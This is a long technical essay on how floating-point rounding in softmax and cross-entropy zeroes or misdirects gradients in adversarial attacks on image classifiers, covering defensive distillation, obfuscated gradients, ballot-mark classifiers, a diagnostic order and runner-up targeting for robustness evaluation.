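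Standard softmax code first subtracts the largest logit from all of them, because exp(z) overflows single precision when z is above about 88. The predicted class's exponential is then exp(0) = 1, and the denominator is 1 + S, where S is the sum of the other classes' exponentials. If S is small enough, the denominator rounds to exactly 1, so the predicted class's probability is 1 and both the loss and that class's gradient entry are 0. The runner-up's gradient entry is exp(z_2 − z_1) divided by 1, and it keeps nearly all its digits because this calculation doesn't add it to a larger number.

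Maaz (2026), in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, derives the point at which this happens. With b significant bits, the next number above 1 is 1 + 2^(1−b). A computer that rounds to the nearest number discards any addition smaller than half that step, so S disappears when it is below 2^(−b). If the runner-up accounts for nearly all of S, the condition becomes

Δ > b · ln 2

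For single precision, this is 24 × 0.693 = 16.6. For half precision, a 16-bit format with 11 significant bits, it is 7.6. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) puts the single-precision cut-off for S at 2⁻²³, or a gap of 15.9. That would be right if computers always rounded down, but they normally round to the nearest representable number.

The logits 20, 2 and −5 have a gap of 18 between the largest two, so in single precision the computed gradient is (0, 1.523 × 10⁻⁸, 1.389 × 10⁻¹¹). Maaz found the same pattern in PyTorch by generating random logits and checking whether the derivatives of each softmax output summed to zero. In double precision, which has 53 significant bits and a threshold of 36.7, the check failed for the logits 0 and 37 because the derivative of the larger output was zero with respect to its own logit but −8.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ with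 respect to the other.

The missing entry changes the direction of the attack. The exact input gradient is proportional to ∇ₓz_2 − ∇ₓz_1, so it raises the runner-up's logit and lowers the predicted class's. The computed one is proportional to ∇ₓz_2 alone. The table shows four invented pixels, with the change in each logit per unit increase in the pixel's value:

| Pixel | Predicted class's logit | Runner-up's logit | Exact sign | Computed sign |
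|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | +1 | + | + |
| B | +3 | +1 | − | + |
| C | −1 | −2 | − | − |
| D | −3 | −1 | + | − |

Brightening pixel B raises both logits, but it raises the predicted class's logit more, so the attack should darken the pixel. The attack brightens it instead because the computed gradient has the wrong sign there. If each pixel moves by α, following the exact signs narrows the gap between the logits by 8α, whereas following the computed signs leaves the gap unchanged.

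The average harm depends on how similarly the two logits respond to the pixels. Suppose the entries of both logit gradients follow normal distributions with mean zero and the same spread. If the two gradients are independent, the computed signs move a quarter of the pixels the wrong way, and the step narrows the gap by 71% of the amount it should. If their correlation is 0.9, as it might be for two classes that look alike, 43% of the pixels move the wrong way and the step narrows the gap by only 22% of that amount. Rounding at this stage therefore weakens an attack considerably but does not necessarily stop it.

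The errors start a little before the threshold. At a gap of 15, S is 3.06 × 10⁻⁷, but single precision rounds 1 + S to 1 + 3.58 × 10⁻⁷, so the predicted class's gradient entry is about 17% too large. At a gap of 16.5 it is about 75% too large, and just past 16.6 it drops to zero.

Yu and colleagues bound this kind of error by dividing the largest rounding error of the number format by the size of the gradient term for the runner-up, and they design a loss to keep this ratio small. For the logits 20, 2 and −5, with a rounding error of 2⁻²³ and a gradient of size 1 for z_2 − z_1, the bound is about 8, so the error could be about eight times as large as the gradient. This bound is very pessimistic, because a rounding error of 2⁻²³ arises only for numbers near 1, and the runner-up's entry is far from 1.

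### When every entry underflows

At larger gaps, the runner-up's entry also becomes zero. The smallest positive number in single precision is 2⁻¹⁴⁹, or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, counting subnormal numbers, which have fewer significant bits than usual. Anything below half of that, 2⁻¹⁵⁰, rounds to zero. The runner-up's entry is about e^(−Δ), so it becomes zero when the gap exceeds 150 × ln 2 ≈ 104. In half precision, the smallest positive number is 2⁻²⁴, so the limit is 25 × ln 2 ≈ 17.3.

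Some hardware and software replace subnormal numbers with zero to save time. The limit then depends on the smallest normal number, which is 2⁻¹²⁶ in single precision and 2⁻¹⁴ in half precision. Barron and colleagues' figure of about 88 for single precision fits this case. The table gives the gap at which each change happens, including for bfloat16, another 16-bit format with the range of single precision but only 8 significant bits.

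| Format | Predicted class's entry becomes zero | All entries become zero | All entries become zero, without subnormals |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 5.5 | 92.9 | 87.3 |
| Half precision | 7.6 | 17.3 | 9.7 |
| Single precision | 16.6 | 104.0 | 87.3 |
| Double precision | 36.7 | 745.1 | 708.4 |

These figures assume that the program subtracts the largest logit first, rounds to the nearest representable number and uses the same format throughout the softmax. The first column also assumes that the runner-up contributes nearly all of S. If 999 of 1,000 classes tie for second place, S is 999 times larger, and the predicted class's entry stays nonzero until the gap is 6.9 units wider. If the program adds the exponentials to 1 one at a time, the entry can reach zero before then, because each exponential may be too small to change the sum. The last two columns don't depend on S, because each entry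 underflows separately.

The arctic fox's gap of 15 is just under the single-precision threshold of 16.6. In half precision, the gradient entry for its predicted class would be zero whatever the logits of the other 998 classes. A gap of 104 is far less likely for that network because its largest logit on a genuine image was about 52, but some defences make the logits much larger.

Adversarial images can have even larger gaps between the two largest logits. Ozbulak and colleagues kept optimising images after the network classified them as a radio with a confidence of 1, and reached top logits of about 100, 500 and 4,000, with second-largest logits between about 10 and 40. For speed, they used the gradients of the raw logits instead of the cross-entropy. In single precision, the cross-entropy gradient would have reached zero by the time the gap was 104.

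Once every entry of the gradient is zero, a sign step leaves every pixel unchanged, so the next gradient is also zero and PGD makes no further progress. A random start helps only if it lands where the gap is below the limit.

Backpropagation can make the gradient reach zero at a smaller gap. It multiplies the logit gradient by weights and other derivatives at each layer, and a product can underflow even though the logit gradient did not. The fox's runner-up entry is about 3 × 10⁻⁷, which half precision can represent, but multiplying it by a weight of 0.05 gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, which rounds to zero. A factor r below 1 lowers the limit on the gap by ln(1/r), in this case by about 3. Large weights in the layers that backpropagation reaches next can't restore the gradient, because they are multiplied by zero.

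Averaging the loss over a batch has the same effect, since it divides every gradient by the number of inputs. Barron and colleagues trained small networks in single precision on sums modulo 31 and found that the gradients underflowed at a gap of about 81, not 87. If the training set held half of the 961 possible sums, as in their other runs on this task, averaging over 480 examples lowers the limit by ln 480 = 6.2, which accounts for the difference. An attacker can avoid the division by summing the losses instead of averaging them.

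Mixed precision can also turn small gradient entries into zeros. PyTorch's automatic mode, for instance, computes softmax in single precision and many other operations in half precision. During backpropagation, an entry of 10⁻⁹ can still be nonzero when it leaves the softmax and then become zero in the layer before it. Multiplying the loss by 65,536 before backpropagation raises the half-precision limit from 17.3 to about 28.4 without changing any gradient signs, but it can't restore an entry that was already zero when it left the softmax.

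Attacks under a Euclidean limit usually divide the gradient by its length, which should make its size irrelevant, but computing the length requires squaring the entries. In single precision, the squares fall below the normal range once the entries are smaller than 2⁻⁶³, which corresponds to a gap of about 44. Such an attack can therefore fail at less than half the gap that stops a sign step.

### Softmax Collapse and the proposed fix

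Prieto and colleagues coined the term Softmax Collapse for the rounding of the predicted class's entry to zero. They were studying grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns to get new ones right, and they found that collapse could stop this later learning. On addition modulo 113, learning stopped earlier in single than in double precision, and earlier with less training data. They sometimes describe the gradients of the affected examples as zero, but their formula gives zero only for the correct class. They set the correct class's entry to zero by hand to check that this was enough, and generalisation stopped in much the same way.

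Prieto and colleagues found that, after memorisation, the weight updates mostly scaled up the logits, which explains how the gaps between them become so large. Guo and colleagues explained overconfidence in a similar way, and the explanation also applies to classifiers under attack.

Barron and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, proposed new code for the loss in October 2026. The standard code forms 1 + S and then subtracts 1, whereas theirs never adds S to 1 directly:

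1. Subtract the label's logit from all the others, and add up the exponentials of the differences. This gives S without the 1.
2. Compute the loss as log(1 + S) with log1p, a library function that stays accurate when S is tiny.
3. Compute each other class's gradient entry as its exponential divided by 1 + S, and the label's entry as minus the sum of these.

The label's entry is then −S / (1 + S). Even if the denominator rounds to 1, S is still in the numerator. For the logits 20, 2 and −5, this gives the correct gradient in single precision.

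Maaz found that an earlier version of the code returned NaN (an invalid value) when all the logits but one were effectively minus infinity. This doesn't happen with a classifier's ordinary logits, but it does happen inside transformers, which use minus infinity to hide some inputs from others. Maaz's fix also uses log1p. Barron and colleagues have since corrected the published code and say that the version used in their experiments never had the error.

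The experiments show that the missing entry matters in training. On one modular arithmetic task, a network with the standard loss reached 61% accuracy on new examples, then hit the single-precision threshold and fell to 23%. The same network with the new loss reached 85%. Barron and colleagues didn't test attacks, so how the fix would affect them has to be inferred from the arithmetic.

In single precision, this fix would restore the correct direction for gaps between 16.6 and about 104, so a sign step would again lower the predicted class's logit as well as raise the runner-up's. Beyond 104, S itself rounds to zero and the fix has no effect. The gradient would also still be as small as the exact formula makes it, which would weaken raw-gradient steps, penalties and sums over many inputs as before. A white-box attacker could use the fix without the defender's cooperation, since the attacker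 reads the logits and computes the loss separately. Converting the logits to double precision before the softmax would work almost as well, because the predicted class's entry would not become zero until the gap reached 36.7.

Barron and colleagues also fixed a related bug, Softmax Cancellation, which affects attacks that use the full probability vector as a pseudo-label. Standard code computes the two sets of probabilities slightly differently, so at the unaltered input it returns rounding noise of around 10⁻⁸ in single precision instead of a zero gradient. A sign step turns this noise into a full-sized step in an arbitrary direction, which acts as an accidental random start. With the fix, an attack without a random start would not move.

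Attackers who kept the standard loss could be worse off if defenders adopted the new one for training. In single precision, Barron and colleagues' networks for addition modulo 31 finished training with average gaps of roughly 13 to 15 under the standard loss, below the threshold of 16.6. Under the new loss, the average gaps were between 18 and 37, depending on Adam's constant. The networks were tiny and trained for thousands of passes over a few hundred sums, and Barron and colleagues say such extreme gaps are uncommon in standard large-scale training.

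## Where zero gradients were observed and how to recognise them

The best-known early case of vanished gradients is defensive distillation, a training method that Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2016 to protect networks against attack. It cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. But in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that the protected networks were still easy to fool. The older attacks had failed mainly because they no longer received a usable gradient.

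### Defensive distillation

The method uses a softmax with a temperature T, which divides every logit by T before taking exponentials. It has four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, at a high temperature such as T = 100.
2. Run the teacher on the training images at the same temperature and keep its full probability vectors.
3. Train a second network of the same design on these vectors instead of the plain labels, again at temperature T.
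4. Use the second network with the temperature set to 1.

The change of temperature in the last step causes the saturation. Suppose training pushes the network to give the right class a probability of about 0.999. That takes a gap of about 7 between the largest two logits after division by T, so at T = 100 the raw logits have a gap of 700. When the temperature drops to 1, the softmax receives the full gap of 700, and in single precision every gradient entry is zero once the gap exceeds about 104. Carlini and Wagner added up the absolute values of each image's logits and found an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100.

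The defence appeared stronger at higher temperatures. In the original evaluation on MNIST, the attack success rate was 91% at T = 1, 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100.

These were targeted attacks, and in exact arithmetic the gradient of the cross-entropy for a wrong target class does not vanish. The derivative with respect to the target's logit is p_t − 1, which is close to −1 when the network is confident in another class. Carlini and Wagner trace the zeros to the softmax outputs. If a program computes p_t before taking the logarithm, p_t may already have rounded to zero, which leaves no usable gradient. Computing the loss directly from the logits avoids this problem.

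Replacing the loss with a difference of logits fixed an older attack that uses L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser. Dividing the logits by T before the softmax also worked. Carlini and Wagner's attacks, which use logits, fooled the distilled networks on every image tested. With distillation, the average Euclidean length of the perturbation for a random target rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Distillation may therefore have made the CIFAR-10 network somewhat harder to attack, but much less so than the 0.5% success rate suggested.

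FGSM still failed after the division by T, and Carlini and Wagner couldn't explain why. Saturation therefore accounts for most of the apparent robustness, but perhaps not all of it.

### Dividing the logits of a single model

Distillation changes a network's weights as well as the size of its logits. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) isolated the effect of logit size by dividing the logits of one robust CIFAR-10 network (Atzmon et al., 2019) by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Like temperature scaling, this division changes no predictions, so all four versions are equally robust and any difference in measured robustness must come from the attack.

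Croce and Hein ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy at ε = 0.031, using 1,000 test images. They recorded what share of the gradient entries was exactly zero on the correctly classified images. With the logits at their original scale, nearly every entry was zero and PGD had almost no effect. Dividing the logits alone restored the gradient and gave a much lower robust accuracy.

Their tests of the same network on the full test set show how large the error was. They used Auto-PGD (APGD), their version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The network correctly classified 81.30% of the unaltered images and 79.67% after APGD on the cross-entropy. A targeted attack on a ratio of logit differences reduced accuracy to 41.16%. Even Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only tries random square-shaped changes, reduced it to 47.99%.

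The network's creators had reported 43.17%, so they had evidently not relied on a plain cross-entropy attack. Someone who downloaded the network and ran that attack would have overestimated its robustness by nearly 40 points.

### Ballot marks and networks without a defence

Both of these networks came from attempts to resist attacks. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) found zero gradients in networks with no defence, and they believe they were the first to do so. They studied the machines that count paper ballots in the United States, which have to decide whether the small oval beside a candidate's name, called a bubble, is marked or blank. An attacker who controls the printing could add a faint pattern to a blank bubble so that the machine counts it as a vote. None of the networks in the study comes from a real machine.

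The researchers collected 42,679 greyscale images of blank and filled bubbles, each 40 by 50 pixels. A larger set added 423,703 artificial borderline marks, which they call swatches. They trained six classifiers on each set and looked for zero gradients in three of them: a linear classifier (SVM), a small convolutional network (SimpleCNN) and a deeper one (ResNet-20). For each, they chose 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles that it classified correctly, ran 20 steps of PGD, and checked whether the largest gradient entry was exactly zero. The table counts the images with a zero gradient at the first step:

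| Training images | Classifier | Marked, of 500 | Blank, of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubbles | SVM | 0 | 0 |
| Bubbles | SimpleCNN | 500 | 0 |
| Bubbles | ResNet-20 | 500 | 500 |
| Bubbles and swatches | SVM | 0 | 0 |
| Bubbles and swatches | SimpleCNN | 498 | 0 |
| Bubbles and swatches | ResNet-20 | 23 | 156 |

These networks correctly classify more than 99.9% of bubbles, so their near-certainty is mostly justified. Because they classified all the chosen images correctly, each image's true label is the same as its predicted class, and an attacker using pseudo-labels would have got the same zero gradients.

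The average confidences are consistent with the counts. On blank bubbles, the SimpleCNN trained without swatches gave the wrong class an average probability of 1.4 × 10⁻²¹, which corresponds to a logit gap of about 48. That gap is too small for every gradient entry to underflow in single precision. On marked bubbles, the wrong class's probability was zero. Softmax outputs must add up to 1, but some of the other average confidences in the study don't, so the counts are more reliable evidence.

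Mahmood and colleagues traced the zero gradients to the softmax by recomputing ResNet-20's last layer for two similar swatches. One had logits of 49.2 and −48.6, a gap of 97.8, and a zero gradient. The other had logits of 18.5 and −18.1, a gap of 36.6, and a nonzero gradient. At the larger gap, the wrong class's probability is 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³, which single precision can represent as a subnormal number. The gradient was therefore zero either because the hardware or software replaced subnormal numbers with zero, or because a later multiplication made the value too small to store.

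The researchers also suspect TF32, a number format that NVIDIA's chips use for convolutions. TF32 keeps fewer digits than single precision but has the same range, so by itself it should hardly change when values underflow.

Their count covers only gradients in which every entry is zero. At a logit gap of 36.6, the predicted class's entry has already rounded to zero in single precision, but this is not counted. The rounding probably does little harm here, since each logit is nearly the negative of the other and a change that raises one lowers the other. With more classes, the same rounding could make the attack change many pixels in the wrong direction.

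To repair the attack, Mahmood and colleagues adapted the DLR loss, a ratio of logit differences that Croce and Hein had used. The ratio needs at least three classes, so they kept only its numerator, which for two classes is the wrong logit minus the right one. They ran APGD with this loss and with the cross-entropy, again on 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles. The table gives the robust accuracy of the three convolutional networks, of which VGG-16 is the largest.

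| Classifier and training images | Loss | ε = 8/255 | ε = 32/255 | ε = 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleCNN, with swatches | Cross-entropy | 82.5% | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| SimpleCNN, with swatches | Modified DLR | 82.4% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, with swatches | Cross-entropy | 100% | 2.0% | 45.3% |
| VGG-16, with swatches | Modified DLR | 100% | 2.3% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, with swatches | Cross-entropy | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.4% |
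| ResNet-20, with swatches | Modified DLR | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, bubbles only | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-20, bubbles only | Modified DLR | 100% | 92.1% | 0% |

At ε = 255/255 the attacker can replace the image with any other, so a working attack must reduce accuracy to 0%. The modified loss does this for every network, while cross-entropy fails to do it for any network in the table. SimpleCNN's 49.8% accuracy at ε = 32/255 presumably comes from the marked bubbles, nearly all of which had a zero gradient. The two losses gave almost identical results for the SVM and for CaiT, one of two transformer networks in the study.

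The modified loss also shows which models were actually robust. ResNet-20 trained only on bubbles still resists the attack at ε = 8/255, so the cross-entropy result happened to be correct for this model. When the training set includes swatches, the same architecture falls to 0% at ε = 4/255.

Ordinary PGD on the cross-entropy left that second ResNet-20 at 16.6% accuracy for every ε from 4/255 to 255/255. This is close to the 17.9% of images that had a zero gradient at the first step, as expected if PGD never changed those images. APGD did worse as ε grew. Its first step is 2ε, so a larger ε may have moved more images into regions where the gradient was zero.

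FGSM on the cross-entropy reduced the bubbles-only ResNet-20's accuracy to 50% at ε = 64/255 and 0% at 255/255. This conflicts with the zero-gradient test, in which all 1,000 images had zero gradients and so gave a single-step attack no direction to follow. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but the two experiments may have computed the gradient differently.

Even with a usable gradient, an attack can fail once the image is printed and scanned. Blank bubbles attacked at ε = 16/255 still fooled the SVM every time after this step, but they fooled ResNet-20 only 3.8% of the time.

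### Operations that block or randomise the gradient

An attack can lack a useful gradient even when the classifier is far from certain. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference and found that seven relied on obstructing the attacker's gradient. They describe three kinds of obstruction and a way around each.

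Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the network contains a step without a useful derivative, or because of numerical instability. For example, if a step rounds pixels to a few brightness levels, tiny changes to a pixel usually leave the rounded value unchanged, so the derivative is exactly zero. The attacker can run the network unchanged but replace that step with a smooth approximation during backpropagation. When the step only cleans up the image and its output is close to its input, the identity function is often good enough.

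Stochastic gradients arise when a defence transforms the input at random. A gradient from one random draw may point the wrong way, so the attacker averages the gradients over many draws.

Athalye and colleagues use "vanishing or exploding gradients" for a problem caused by very long computations, such as a defence that runs an optimisation loop on every image before classifying it. The attacker can get around this by searching over a different variable, whose gradient doesn't have to pass through the loop. Although the gradients of a saturated softmax also vanish, it is closer to their first category, shattered gradients, because the problem is numerical.

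Attacks using these remedies reduced the accuracy of six of the seven defences to between 0% and 9%, and that of the seventh to 55%. Attacking a network that is merely saturated would require none of these remedies, and fixing the softmax would not have broken these defences.

The same holds for a defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which makes the network's output jump as the input changes. In Croce and Hein's tests, switching APGD from the cross-entropy to the targeted DLR loss lowered the defence's robust accuracy from 39.99% to 32.34%. Square Attack, which doesn't need a gradient, lowered it to 20.44%, and to 8.0% in a longer run on 500 images. The main obstacle for APGD was the jumps caused by the network's activations rather than the choice of loss.

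### Loss surfaces that mislead

A gradient can also be accurate and of reasonable size and still fail to guide the attack to an adversarial example. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to extra training penalties on the logits. Two of the penalties that require less computation made the attacker's search harder without making the network more robust. The outcome of PGD also depended heavily on its settings, so a single failed run was weak evidence of robustness.

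Label smoothing can have a similar effect. It lowers the training target for the correct class from 1 to 1 − δ and divides δ among the other classes. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) trained a network on CIFAR-10 using one-step attacks from a large random start. Without smoothing, 20 steps of PGD reduced its accuracy to 0%. With δ = 0.75 and everything else unchanged, accuracy under the same attack was about 75%. The effect was much weaker when they trained on ten-step attacks.

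Saturation cannot explain this. At δ = 0.75, the target is 0.25 for the correct class and 0.083 for each of the other nine, so a network that fitted its targets exactly would have a logit gap of only ln 3, or about 1.1. Naseer and colleagues argue that smoothing flattens the loss near the training images and leaves adversarial examples further away. Their attack avoids the flat region by using attack directions computed on a second network trained without smoothing.

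Tests of Feature Scattering, a published defence that uses label smoothing, support Croce and Hein's diagnosis. The defence's creators reported 60.6% robust accuracy. Croce and Hein measured 64.42% with APGD on the cross-entropy, but 36.64% with their four attacks combined.

Very small logits can also weaken an attack. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab et al., 2021) examined a CIFAR-10 network whose logits were all close to zero and whose highest confidence on any image was below 0.51. APGD with the cross-entropy loss reduced its accuracy to 52.34%. When the logits were rescaled to a fixed range, the same attack reduced it to 18.29%. Another network in the study had very large logits, and its accuracy under attack was 19.12% with the cross-entropy loss and 0.05% with the DLR loss.

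Schwinn and colleagues attribute the failure on small logits to a loss that barely changes from step to step. The attack may also fail because the input gradient weights each wrong class by its probability. When the logits are almost equal, so are these weights, and the attack follows roughly the average of the directions towards the nine wrong classes instead of moving towards the nearest one. Enlarging the logits shifts the weight to the runner-up.

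### The divergence of a prediction from itself

Some attacks use no label and try only to move the model's output away from what it was. The usual measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(x′) = q_1 log[q_1 / p_1(x′)] + … + q_K log[q_K / p_K(x′)]

As before, q_k and p_k(x′) are the probabilities of class k at the unaltered and the altered input. The divergence equals the cross-entropy with the full probability vector q as pseudo-label, minus a constant, so its derivative with respect to the logit z_k is p_k(x′) − q_k.

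At the unaltered input, p_k equals q_k and the gradient is zero, whether the model's confidence is 50% or 99.99999%. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and positive otherwise, so the attack starts at the minimum of the function it is meant to maximise.

Such attacks therefore need a random start. Suppose a small random change to the cat photograph from the first section raises the dog logit by 0.1 and leaves the other two unchanged. The dog probability then rises from 0.118 to 0.129, and the dog entry of the gradient becomes 0.011, which a sign step can use immediately.

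Virtual adversarial training, which Miyato and colleagues developed for learning from unlabelled data, makes more systematic use of the random start. Both the divergence and its slope are zero at x, so for a small perturbation r the first term that matters is the second-order one:

D(x + r) ≈ ½ rᵀHr

H is the matrix of second derivatives of D at x. Among all perturbations of a given Euclidean length, the one that makes this expression largest points along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue. H has a row and a column for every pixel value, so computing it is impractical for large images, but power iteration finds the direction without it:

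1. Choose a random direction d of length 1.
2. Compute the gradient of D at x + ξd, where ξ is a small number. This is approximately ξHd.
3. Rescale the result to length 1 and use it as the new d.
4. Repeat if necessary, then set r = εd.

Each pass multiplies the component of d along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so d gradually turns toward the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. A single pass is common in practice. The approximation gives r and −r the same value, so it does not show which of the two directions leads to the nearer class boundary.

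Neither method eliminates saturation. For example, with logits of 20, 2 and −5, raising the runner-up's logit by 0.1 gives a gradient entry of only 1.6 × 10⁻⁹.

### A diagnostic order

Four checks distinguish most of these causes. They work with predicted or true labels, and an attacker without true labels can track the flip rate instead of robust accuracy.

A check for zero gradients records the images for which every gradient entry is exactly zero, at the unaltered input and after each step, in the same number format as the attack. It covers the gradient with respect to the logits and the gradient with respect to the pixels separately. If the logit gradient is zero, the problem is in the softmax or the loss. If only the pixel gradient is zero, something inside the network blocks it, such as a rounding step, or the numbers underflow during backpropagation. Zeros on every image at the first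 step that disappear after a random start suggest that the loss measures divergence from the model's own output. Isolated zero entries may be harmless, because some pixels have no influence on the output.

The next thing to check is the logit gap of the affected images. If the logit gradient is zero and the gap exceeds about 87 in single precision, saturation is the likely cause. Saturation does not explain zeros at a gap of 2 or 3. A gap between about 17 and 87 is a warning even when the zero count shows no problem, because the predicted class's entry has probably been rounded to zero and the gradient direction may be wrong. If all the logits are nearly equal, the attack may have the opposite problem.

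The next step is to divide the logits by a constant before the softmax, preferably one chosen separately for each image to bring the gap down to a few units. Too large a divisor makes the probabilities almost equal. For example, dividing a gap of 18 by 1,000 leaves 0.018. If more images flip after rescaling, a flaw in the attack caused the earlier result. If the logit gradient returns but the pixel gradient stays at zero, the network is blocking the gradient. If both gradients return and the attack still fails, the loss surface may be misleading or the classifier may be robust.

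The last check is to replace the cross-entropy with a difference of logits. It comes after rescaling because it changes both the size of the gradient and the classes that the attack pushes towards. With two classes, only the size changes, so a correctly rescaled cross-entropy gives the same sign steps. With more classes, a further rise in the flip rate means that the cross-entropy was pushing towards too many classes or the wrong ones.

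*Defeating Zero Gradients*, a tutorial for the open-source attack library SecML-Torch, diagnoses a failed attack on a distilled MNIST network. PGD with 200 steps and ε = 0.3 fooled the network on none of three images. The tutorial tracks the length of the gradient, attributes the failure to the saturated softmax, and switches to a logit difference, which fools the network on all three. Perturbations computed on the teacher network also fooled it on all three. Although three images are too few to establish much about the network, they are enough to show that an attack is broken.

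If the logit difference also fails, the next step is to look for the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list. An attack is probably defective if a single step works better than many, a gradient-free attack works better than a gradient-based one, random sampling finds adversarial examples that the attack misses, an unlimited perturbation doesn't always succeed, or a larger ε doesn't help. The ballot networks showed several of these signs. Naseer and colleagues warn that defences with label smoothing generally pass such tests, so a clean result should still be followed by an attack that takes its directions from another network. Robustness becomes the more likely explanation only if that attack fails too.

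## Why the runner-up class gives a usable gradient

When the predicted class is the label, the gradient fades because its total weight is 1 − p_1, the combined probability of all the other classes. The attacker can't raise this weight without changing the input, but can compute the loss for a different class. The cross-entropy gradient for a class t has a total weight of 1 − p_t, which is almost 1 when the model gives t a very low probability. So the attacker can lower the loss for a wrong class instead, and the obvious candidate is the runner-up.

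### From a tiny weight to a full one

The case for the runner-up rests on three premises:

1. An attacker who only wants to change the prediction succeeds as soon as some other logit overtakes the predicted class's, and the runner-up's logit has the least ground to make up.
2. In terms of the logits, the direction that lowers the cross-entropy of a class t fastest is the one-hot vector of t minus the probabilities.
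3. When the model is nearly certain, its probabilities are themselves almost the one-hot vector of the predicted class.

It follows that lowering the runner-up's loss pushes its logit up with a weight of almost 1, pushes the predicted class's logit down with a weight of almost 1, and leaves the rest nearly alone. This is the gradient of z_2 − z_1, the difference that has to become positive. For the input, the same statement reads

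−∇ₓL(x, 2) = Σ_(j≠2) p_j ∇ₓ(z_2 − z_j) ≈ ∇ₓ(z_2 − z_1)

because p_1 is close to 1 and every other p_j is close to 0. The table compares the two directions for the logits 20, 2 and −5:

| Class | Logit | Raising the predicted class's loss | Lowering the runner-up's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 20 | −1.524 × 10⁻⁸ | −0.99999998 |
| Runner-up | 2 | +1.523 × 10⁻⁸ | +0.99999998 |
| Third | −5 | +1.389 × 10⁻¹¹ | −1.389 × 10⁻¹¹ |

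The two large entries are now about 66 million times as large. Rounding is also harmless now, because single precision changes 0.99999998 to exactly 1, an error of only two parts in a hundred million. Before, it rounded the predicted class's tiny entry to 0. The runner-up's loss gives the correct sign for all four of the invented pixels used earlier to show the effect of that missing entry. Even at a gap of 200, the entries would be −1 and +1, as long as the program computes the loss directly from the logits.

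Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, state a similar result for any target. If the model gives some other class a probability of at least 0.9, they approximate the target's cross-entropy gradient by the gradient of that class's logit minus the target's. This can be a rough approximation. At a confidence of 0.9, the predicted class's term in the exact gradient has a weight of 0.9 rather than 1, and the remaining classes share up to 0.1.

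Their result holds for any target, so gradient size is no reason to prefer the runner-up. Targeting the third class in the example would give equally large entries, almost −1 for the predicted class and +1 for the third, but the attack would have to close a gap of 25 instead of 18. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024) apply the size argument to targets in general in *Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution over Global Exploration*. They want to find out which pixels matter to a prediction, and they observe that an untargeted gradient gives class j a weight of only p_j, while a gradient that targets j gives it 1 − p_j. They therefore attack several targets, starting with the runner-up and continuing in order of confidence.

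Only the first premise is a reason to choose the runner-up over other classes, and it is the weakest of the three. It concerns distances between logits, but the attacker's limit applies to pixels. A lower-ranked class can therefore have a nearer boundary in pixel space. *On the reversibility of adversarial attacks* (2022) provides some evidence that the ranking is a useful guide. When untargeted attacks changed a ResNet-50's predictions for scene photographs in 365 classes, the new class was the original runner-up in 41.10% of cases for a form of FGSM and 65.79% for DeepFool, which looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches a boundary.

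### Two classes, and more than two

With two classes, the replacement changes only the size of the gradient. Each sum has a single term:

- Raising the loss of class 1 follows p_2 ∇ₓ(z_2 − z_1).
- Lowering the loss of class 2 follows p_1 ∇ₓ(z_2 − z_1).

With two classes, the runner-up loss gives a gradient in the same direction as the pseudo-label loss, but longer by a factor of p_1 / p_2 = e^Δ. A sign step ignores this factor in exact arithmetic, so PGD would produce the same image with either loss. The longer gradient helps when computers' limited precision would round the shorter one to zero, or when an attack uses the gradient's size. The ballot classifiers in which Mahmood and colleagues found zero gradients have two classes, so using the runner-up there would only make the gradient larger, which would repair the zeros that arise in the softmax.

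With three or more classes, lowering the runner-up's loss always gives a different direction from raising the predicted class's loss. For any other class j, raising the predicted class's loss pushes the logit z_j up with weight p_j, the probability of class j, while lowering the runner-up's loss pushes z_j down with the same weight. Softmax never gives a class a probability of exactly zero, so these two entries have opposite signs, and neither direction is a positive multiple of the other.

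How much this matters depends on the runner-up's share of the leftover probability, s = p_2 / (1 − p_1). Yu and colleagues rearrange the untargeted gradient in a way that brings this out. For three classes, their expression becomes

∇ₓL(x, 1) = (1 − p_1) · [∇ₓ(z_2 − z_1) + (1 − s) · ∇ₓ(z_3 − z_2)]

The first term in the brackets closes the gap to the runner-up, while the second diverts the step towards the third class. For the logits 20, 2 and −5, s is 0.999 and the second term has a weight of only 0.0009, so the two losses would give almost the same sign steps if the computer stored the gradients exactly.

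But the untargeted attack and the attack on the runner-up can change a pixel in opposite directions when many classes are nearly tied for second place. Suppose a ten-class network returns logits of 20 for the predicted class, 2 for the runner-up and 1 for each of the other eight. The runner-up has only 25% of the leftover probability, and the other eight share 75%. If brightening a pixel raises z_2 − z_1 by one unit but lowers z_i − z_1 by one unit for each of the other eight classes, the pixel's entry in the untargeted gradient is proportional to 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. The untargeted attack therefore darkens the pixel, while the attack on the runner-up brightens it.

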